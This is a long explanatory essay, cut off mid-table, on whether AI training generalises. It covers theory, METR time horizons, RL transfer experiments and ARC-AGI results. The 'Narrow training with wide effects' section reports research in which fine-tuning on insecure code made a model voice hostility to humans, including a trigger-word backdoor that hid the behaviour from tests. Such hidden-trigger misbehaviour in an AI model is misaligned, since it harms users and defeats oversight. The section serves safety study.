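error on new cases ≤ error on familiar cases + D + λ

D measures how different the new cases are from the familiar ones for this learner. Any two rules the learner could adopt will disagree at some rate on familiar cases and at some rate on new ones. D is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs of rules. λ is the lowest combined error that a single rule could achieve on both kinds of case. If no rule works for both, λ is large and the bound guarantees little.

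The proof compares the rule the model learned with the rule that has the lowest combined error on familiar and new cases. The learned rule can be wrong on a new case only if the best rule is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher on new cases than on familiar ones, and they disagree on a familiar case only when at least one of them is wrong. Adding D to the best rule's error rate on new cases and both rules' error rates on familiar cases gives the bound.

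Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in images from its old scanner, and the model makes errors on 2% of those images. If D for a new scanner is 15 percentage points and λ is 1 percentage point, the model's error on the new scanner is at most 18%. Training on ten times as many images from the old scanner might reduce the error on that scanner to 1%, but the bound for the new scanner would fall only to 17%.

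The old scanner stamps a small mark on every image from the cancer ward. A rule based on tumours and a rule based on the mark give the same answer on almost all the old images, but different answers on many images from a scanner that leaves no mark. The model can't learn which rule is right from more old images, but it could from images taken by twenty other scanners, because some of them would contain tumours without marks. If this broader training reduced D to 4 points and the model still made errors on 2% of its training images, the bound would be 7%.

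Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound in which the number of training cases appears in only one term. That term shrinks with the square root of the number, so 100 times as many cases make it ten times smaller. Two other terms do not shrink as cases are added. One covers a change in the mix of cases, and the other covers a change in the right answers, as when a hospital adopts a new definition of a disease.

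These results help explain why developers pay for so many kinds of RL task. They also support Sutskever's suspicion of tasks that imitate the tests, since such tasks make training more like the tests but not necessarily more like the work models are meant to do.

Both bounds have serious limits. They give the maximum possible error, and the actual error may be far lower. A large neural network can represent so many rules that D may be close to its maximum for almost any change. The bound then shows only that the error is at most 100%, which is true of any system. A developer also needs examples of the new cases to estimate D, and there are none for a job that does not exist yet.

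The central bound also assumes that the model learns nothing from the new cases. In a second setting, Ben-David and colleagues gave the learner many familiar examples and a few new ones. They worked out how much weight it should put on each kind, given how different the two kinds are, how many examples it has and how complex its rules can be. This is closer to what Sutskever has in mind, because his learner would spend months in a new job. But the learner in their theory only chooses from a fixed set of rules using the examples it is given, while an employee can also ask questions and decide what to practise.

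### Whether small errors ruin long tasks

LeCun's objection to language models concerns the length of their answers. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an answer of 1,000 steps is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 steps is correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

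The algebra is not disputed, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that it assumes errors are independent and cannot be undone, and that only data can show whether real systems behave that way. If a model catches and repairs 90% of its errors, its effective error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and it succeeds at 1,000-step tasks 90% of the time. But repair at a fixed rate only postpones the decay. At 10,000 steps the success rate is back to 37%, so a model that works for very long periods must keep getting better at noticing mistakes or check its work at the end.

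Whether errors are independent matters just as much. If a model's error rate per step is 0.01% on nine tasks in ten and 0.91% on the tenth, the average is still 0.1%. But the model now completes 81% of its 1,000-step tasks, because most of its errors fall on tasks it would have failed anyway.

LeCun attributed compounding errors to the models' design, in which they commit to one token at a time. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* attributes them to the training data instead. Published text seldom contains a mistake followed by its correction, so a model trained to imitate it gets little practice at recovering. The post quotes an argument that a large enough collection of models' mistakes, with corrections, is unlikely ever to exist. Reinforcement learning now supplies something similar, because a model practises on its own attempts, including those that go wrong partway through.

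Replacing the design would also require a lot of computation. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that choosing one token at a time makes the probabilities easy to calculate, because the model has to compare only the tokens in its vocabulary. A model that assigned a probability to each whole answer would have to compare it with every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens. Alternative designs approximate this comparison, which defers the computation but doesn't remove it.

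### Converting one level of reliability into another

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents, models that take many actions in pursuit of a task. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. METR summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time. If Ord is right, this horizon is a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

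The model gives the task length T_q that an agent can complete with probability q:

T_q = T_50 × log2(1/q)

METR's data at the time covered 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. The best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord's formula predicts 0.32, which was within the margin of error.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the longest horizon had reached 27 hours and was doubling every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability corresponds to about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. The 99% horizon would need about six doublings to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours, so 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks would arrive about 22 months after 50% reliability. In 2025, when horizons doubled every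 seven months, Ord estimated the same delay at about four years.

On this model, a horizon doubles when the failure rate halves. *Contra LeCun* quotes a sceptic who said that halving an AI model's error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat" but only double the length of its coherent text. If Ord's formula is right, AI companies now halve their models' error rates more than three times a year.

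People did not fit the formula. They succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate would give a success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, but by its own rule each doubling of the length squares the success rate.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would be evidence of an inefficiency in current AI. He also suggested that the pattern could arise because the figures combine people of different ability, and the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

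### Whether the failure rate is constant

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used the Weibull distribution, which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate falls if the parameter k is less than 1, stays constant if k is 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Newer agents had lower failure rates overall but about the same k.

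The formula becomes T_q = T_50 × (log2(1/q))^(1/k), and the difference is large when a user needs high reliability. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50%:

| Required success rate | Task length, constant rate (k = 1) | Task length, falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 2 seconds |

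With k at 0.6, the delay between 50% and 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks grows from 22 months to about 37. The figures in seconds are unreliable because the data contain few tasks that agents almost always complete. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Any fixed curve of this kind also makes the 50% and 80% horizons grow in proportion, but a forum discussion, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, noted that they had begun to diverge by early 2026.

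Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a falling failure rate in horizon data cannot establish that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle into a task, because the average rate can fall even when the rate within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a 10% chance of failure each hour, and half are easy, with a 1% chance. In the first hour, the average chance of failure is 5.5%. By the fortieth hour, almost every attempt at a hard task has already failed, so the average among the surviving attempts is about 1.2%.

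Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. With a constant rate, two attempts at a one-hour task are together as risky as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the rate fell during a task, the two-hour attempt would be safer, because its second hour would be less risky than the first hour of a new attempt. Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no good evidence of a falling rate. For some leading agents, including o3 and GPT-5, the results suggested that the rate rises during a task. In METR's newer data, however, the evidence of a rising rate disappeared for all ten leading agents when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

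The comparison also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this on small open models with a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did worse still on the opening steps of a longer chain. The largest part of the effect came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

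These were arithmetic exercises, not the kind of work METR measures, but they show a fault much like the one Sutskever complained of. Material the models did not yet need made them fail at steps they could otherwise do. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level for short tasks. A company could do the same with real work wherever it can check the intermediate results.

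Zhao also cites a finding that repeated attempts at the same METR task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. An agent's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Trying again often won't help, but a user who could learn which tasks those are might rely on the agent for the rest. A 99% horizon does not measure this concentration, because it averages over all tasks of a given length.

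### Why none of this proves a ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task of generating text or other output has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed at any scale. But a limit on all possible models would also apply to the human-like learner that Sutskever wants to build, so it can't explain why current methods would fall short of that learner.

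The floor in the scaling law is the error that remains in guessing what somebody wrote, so it does not limit ability either. A machine far better at mathematics than any mathematician would still be unable to guess reliably which of two equally good phrasings an author had picked.

Proving that current methods will stall would require showing that a model made by pretraining and RL *must* make at least a certain number of errors in an unfamiliar job, or must need more experience than a person to learn it. Ben-David's bound can't show this because it gives only an upper limit on error. LeCun's formula can't either, because it sets no minimum for e. The theory doesn't guarantee success either, since even if models keep improving with scale, further improvement can become too expensive.

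## Controlled experiments on transfer and on learning new tasks

Theory doesn't settle how well current methods generalise, so researchers need experiments to find out. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide what a model trains on and then test it on something different. Companies keep the training data for the leading commercial models secret, so outsiders can't run these experiments on them. Most experiments on transfer therefore use small open models and artificial tasks.

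### Imitation and trial and error

Developers can teach a pretrained model a new task by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers, or by RL. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues compared the two methods on an 11-billion-parameter model and then changed the rules of the task.

One task was a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a sum that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions and took the test with "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time. Scores on the altered tasks, in per cent, were:

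| Task | Before further training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Streets described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Imitation training made the model worse at the altered tasks, because it kept applying the old rule, while RL made it somewhat better. This fits poorly with Sutskever's complaint about the over-practised student, which concerns RL. But on the card game RL added only three or four points, and it worked only after some imitation training had taught the model to answer in a stable format.

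Imitation may also have done badly because the training was so uniform. Later in 2025, Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues used the same card game but varied the instructions during imitation training, so that the model could not succeed by ignoring them. When they also added worked reasoning to the examples, imitation matched or beat RL. This fits the distribution-shift bound, which implies that more varied training can help where more of the same training does not.

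### Whether RL adds abilities

RL could make a model better by teaching it something new, or by making it more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers compare the trained model with the base model, meaning the version before RL, and let both try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

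pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 5% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 3% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@256 is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. They found this in several families of models. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. RL seemed to have narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

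With many attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing succeeds within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on some of the hardest problems and found at least one sound solution for most of them. They also found that a model could gain abilities by imitating a stronger model's solutions, so the limit came from how RL was done, not from the network.

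*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that standard RL learns from the model's own attempts, so a problem on which every attempt fails provides no success to reinforce. The model therefore learns nothing from the problems that most require a new way of reasoning. The paper argues that a curriculum that leads up to hard problems through easier ones can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

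Longer training might do the same. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. They reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest.

A more recent experiment found evidence for both views. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL when it always chose the most likely next token, but got right after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 randomly sampled attempts, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. Much of the early improvement from RL came from learning to put answers in the required format. But when training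 continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, and this gain reflected better reasoning.

Results can also be misleading because they depend on which model is tested. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues gave one widely used mathematics model random rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Training had apparently brought out behaviours that the first model acquired in pretraining, so an experiment on that model alone could provide little evidence about RL in general. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, also warns that test problems may have leaked into training data.

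On long tasks, it matters much less whether RL creates a new ability or makes an existing one likelier to appear. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right 25% of the time. It will find the proof about once in a trillion attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 97%, it will find the proof more than half the time. In practice, no one could have obtained that proof from the base model, even if on a strict reading of pass@k RL only made an existing solution likelier. RL on the whole proof would not have achieved this, because the model would never have succeeded and so never learned. It would have had to practise on shorter pieces first, as a curriculum allows.

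### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is convenient for studying transfer because answers are easy to check and developers train on it heavily. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open models given extra training in reasoning. Its transferability index divides a model's relative gain in other fields by its relative gain in mathematics. A negative index means the model got worse elsewhere as it got better at mathematics. Most of the models that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other fields.

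These models differed in many ways besides their mathematics training, so the same study also trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. RL improved it in other fields too, while imitation often made it forget general skills. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar split on eight tests of general reasoning. Imitating short worked answers helped little and often did harm, while RL and long worked answers helped, apparently because the model also began to reason at greater length in other subjects. It may have learned a general habit of working carefully more than any mathematical idea.

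The tasks that count as similar for a model are not always the ones a person would expect. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) tested which training examples best prepare a model for a given problem. For example, the problem might be a probability question that requires double counting, which means counting one collection in two ways. The training examples either shared the topic but used another method, or shared the method but came from another topic, such as combinatorics. The study used each group of examples once as the same-topic group and once as the same-method group, so that a group of unusually good examples could not favour either side. Same-method examples prepared the models better in all 40 comparisons, across five base models.

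The models took a method from one branch of mathematics and used it in another, which a student who had only memorised types of exam question would not do. But the branches were close together. Sutskever's comparison of the two students concerns a much bigger change, from contest problems to a programmer's daily work, and none of these experiments measured that.

### Larger and altered puzzles

Another way to test generalisation is to take a puzzle that a model can solve and make it bigger. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten.

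Apple's researchers tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, alongside versions that answered without lengthy reasoning. The versions without lengthy reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model failed almost completely. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Including the correct procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed after about four in a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution. The researchers suggested that the model's training data contained few examples of larger river crossings.

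Alex Lawsen, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, objected to the design of Apple's experiment within days. Some of the river crossings had no solution because the boat was too small for the number of passengers, yet Apple still scored the models as failing them. For the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to write out every move, and they sometimes wrote that they would stop because the list was too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote one correctly.

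Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests that July and found fault with both sides. When the river crossing puzzles had a solution, a model solved them with more than 100 pairs of passengers. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still failed at around eight discs even when they could work in short stages, so the length of the answer did not fully explain the failures. Compounding errors might be another cause.

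By November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had used a small OpenAI model to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and had several copies of the model vote on each move. The model did not have to plan or keep track of a long history, so the result shows what an organised system can do, not that the model had learned to solve larger puzzles by itself. Small models still fail on long histories, as Zhao's chains of sums showed in 2026. The puzzle has become a less informative test of leading models because they can now write and run a program to solve it, as most people would if they could.

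### Narrow training with wide effects

Training sometimes generalises much further than intended, in contrast to the limited generalisation Sutskever complained about. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or people, but the resulting model told users that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for Nazis. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

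The model did not become hostile when the researchers kept the same insecure code in the training examples but had users request it for a computer security class. The change apparently depended on the intention that the examples implied, not on the flawed code alone. In another version, the examples contained flaws only when a particular trigger word appeared. The model then misbehaved only when it saw that word, so tests without it would not have revealed the problem.

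One explanation is that "be malicious" is an easier change for training to make than "write insecure code but behave well otherwise", because it uses a kind of character the model already learned in pretraining and doesn't require an exception. Researchers at OpenAI supported this explanation in June 2025 by finding a pattern of activity inside a model that corresponded to a "toxic persona" and controlled the effect. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues also produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

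Experts surveyed before the original result came out failed to predict it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers can't foresee what will transfer, though it gives little evidence that models can't transfer what they learn. For a company that trains models on thousands of tasks, unpredictable transfer may be a worse problem than weak transfer, because training on more tasks could make up for weak transfer.

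### How the ARC-AGI tests work

The transfer experiments ask what a model takes away from training. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests ask whether it can then learn something new.

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by recolouring every shape according to how many holes it has. The test-taker must work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so remembering old answers should not help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two of them had to solve it. People need about five minutes per task.

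ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or aim. An easy first level lets the player discover the basics, and later levels combine them with new ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also rejected a game as too similar to another if one short program could solve both.

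The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that a single lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the score. Later levels count for more. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1% for that level. An AI that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes 26% more scores about 63%. A middling score can therefore mean either that an AI failed many levels or that it completed them with somewhat more actions than people needed.

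"Humans can solve 100%" means only that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation dropped games that didn't meet this standard. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the others.

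### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation then studied 160 runs by two newer models, which also scored below 1%. The Decoder reported the analysis in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a headline that was out of date within months. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and scores then rose very quickly.

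OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics could barely play these games. It found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it only its past moves and brief notes. In a long game, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and summarise its history when the history grew too long. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

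The foundation now reports results for both setups. The standard setup is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup uses each company's own tools for keeping track of a long task. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the first very high scores on the private games. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the standard setup, from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

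| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure, but found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

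Memory explains much of the difference between the setups. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% however much it reasoned before each move. In the standard setup, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model that can't reason privately does more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which it keeps. People take the test with their memories intact, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison. The foundation still thinks a true AGI should be able to do the test with only its notes.

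### Better learning or targeted training

A model can score highly without being good at learning. A company could generate thousands of similar games and train the model on them until little in the test was new to it. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting, and the foundation believes that something like it happened with the earlier tests, perhaps by accident. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC tasks, the prompt gave the grids only as numbers. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC tasks use for those numbers, so it had evidently seen many such tasks before.

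Success on one version of ARC-AGI has also been a poor guide to success on the next. In ARC Prize's score table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small are nearly level on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, where models must learn games, Sonnet scores 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%, so Inkling's ability to solve the puzzles did not carry over to learning the games. The table does not mark which setup produced each score, and differences in setup may explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

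However, models could do much of the work on a new task before anyone had time to train them for it. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which a model wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what happened on screen, and used it to plan. The system left the model's weights unchanged. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95% on the public games, compared with 13% for the same model in the standard setup. The model could already discover the rules, but people had to show it how to organise the search.

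Such help does not always carry over. The foundation hired researchers to build aids for three public games and then tried them on the others. A model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. GPT-6 Astra, however, later invented similar methods on its own. In the standard setup, it devised a compact notation for the objects in a game and the moves it planned. When the foundation let it run code, it wrote a program for navigating a maze, extended it to handle combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against the screen.

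Small systems have done well too. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The agents tested guesses about each game in short bursts of moves and recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. Their weights did not change during the games. The result shows how much a model can learn through notes alone, though it doesn't measure general ability, because Frieder built the system for this contest. Frieder credits the result to many separate improvements, which fits poorly with the idea that learning requires one missing principle.

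The leading models therefore do learn these games as they play. The private games were unfamiliar in their details, and a system can't finish in half the usual number of moves by trying things at random. It remains unclear how much practice at similar games produced this skill. Action counts exclude everything that happened before the game began, so they don't measure the overall efficiency that Chollet's definition requires. They also exclude cost. GPT-6 Astra's run in the standard setup cost about $475 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game plus $5 for each game they completed.

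The games are also much simpler than a job. Each has fixed rules and a definite end, and most people who finish one take only a few minutes. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) accepted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model was a genuine advance.

Marcus thinks the main open question is how robust this ability is, and expects plenty of trouble with open-ended work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes somewhat similar trouble in GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that scored 100%, which solves extremely hard problems but often misinterprets what the user wanted. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

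### How much data people and models need

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest held since 2023, is meant to measure how much more data language models need than children do. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, which is more than a child needs to learn to talk, or 10 million in a stricter category. Much of the text comes from speech and children's books. The organisers then test each model's grammar and understanding of simple texts.

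In the first contest, the winning design outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first mostly failed. In 2024 the organisers found that entries that used more computing power tended to do better, even though the amount of text was fixed. Some entrants had gone over the same text hundreds of times, which no child does. The 2025 rules allowed only ten passes.

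Much of the gap in data therefore seems avoidable, at least for grammar. But a commercial model needs trillions of words mainly to learn facts and skills that a small child also lacks, and no BabyLM entry can do what a 15-year-old can.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles and solved 44% of the public test tasks in the original ARC-AGI. The same approach solved only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a network of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2. That network is a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, and researchers are still improving such networks quickly.

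### Learning that lasts

Vakde's network learned from the example grids of the test puzzles, with the answers hidden. This is test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights to the problem it is trying to solve. The method helped contestants reach 53.5% on the original ARC-AGI in 2024. In January 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied it to research problems by running RL on one problem at a time. An open model improved on the best known results for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős and wrote faster programs for graphics chips, for a few hundred dollars per problem. However, the method needs a score to optimise, and nothing in the training encourages the model to retain what it learned for the next problem.

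Models have difficulty keeping what they learn because new training tends to overwrite old knowledge. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Ordinary training cut its score on the old questions by 89%. When they updated only the small part of the network's memory that the new facts used most, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

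A model can also write its own training material. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write notes on a passage, train on the notes, and then answer questions without seeing the passage. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. After RL had taught the model to write more useful notes, accuracy reached 47.0%. The model still forgot earlier passages as it trained on later ones.

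Written notes avoid this forgetting, and the best ARC-AGI-3 systems depend on them. But a model has to find and reread its notes, and some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are hard to put into words. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is meant to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether notes could be enough for a worker's first six months in a new job.

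## Measured trends since the stall was predicted

To find out whether AI progress as a whole is slowing down, researchers apply the same measurement to many models released over several years and look for a change in the trend. A 20-minute game can't show this. In the year since Sutskever's prediction, models have completed longer tasks, predicted text better and proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century. None of the main measures shows a clear slowdown, though some have become much harder to interpret.

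### Earlier reports of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model at the time and very expensive to use, yet cheaper reasoning models beat it at mathematics and coding. OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer service within five months.

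GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed people who had expected an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". But GPT-5 was a poor test of whether scaling still works, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a more careful reassessment that month. He had earlier thought that scaling up RL might, by August, let models complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2.3 hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical trend but without great leaps, and he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would automate AI research within a few years. Part of the shortfall came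 from the measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more and better tasks, raised the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours. A model passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months after the date Greenblatt had thought possible.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. People with relevant expertise do each task, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the task's length. A model then tries all the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

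P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and s sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was about an hour and s was about 1, so its predicted chance of success is 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, and a model may finish an "hour-long" task in a few minutes.

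The January 2026 update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Horizon at 50% success | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
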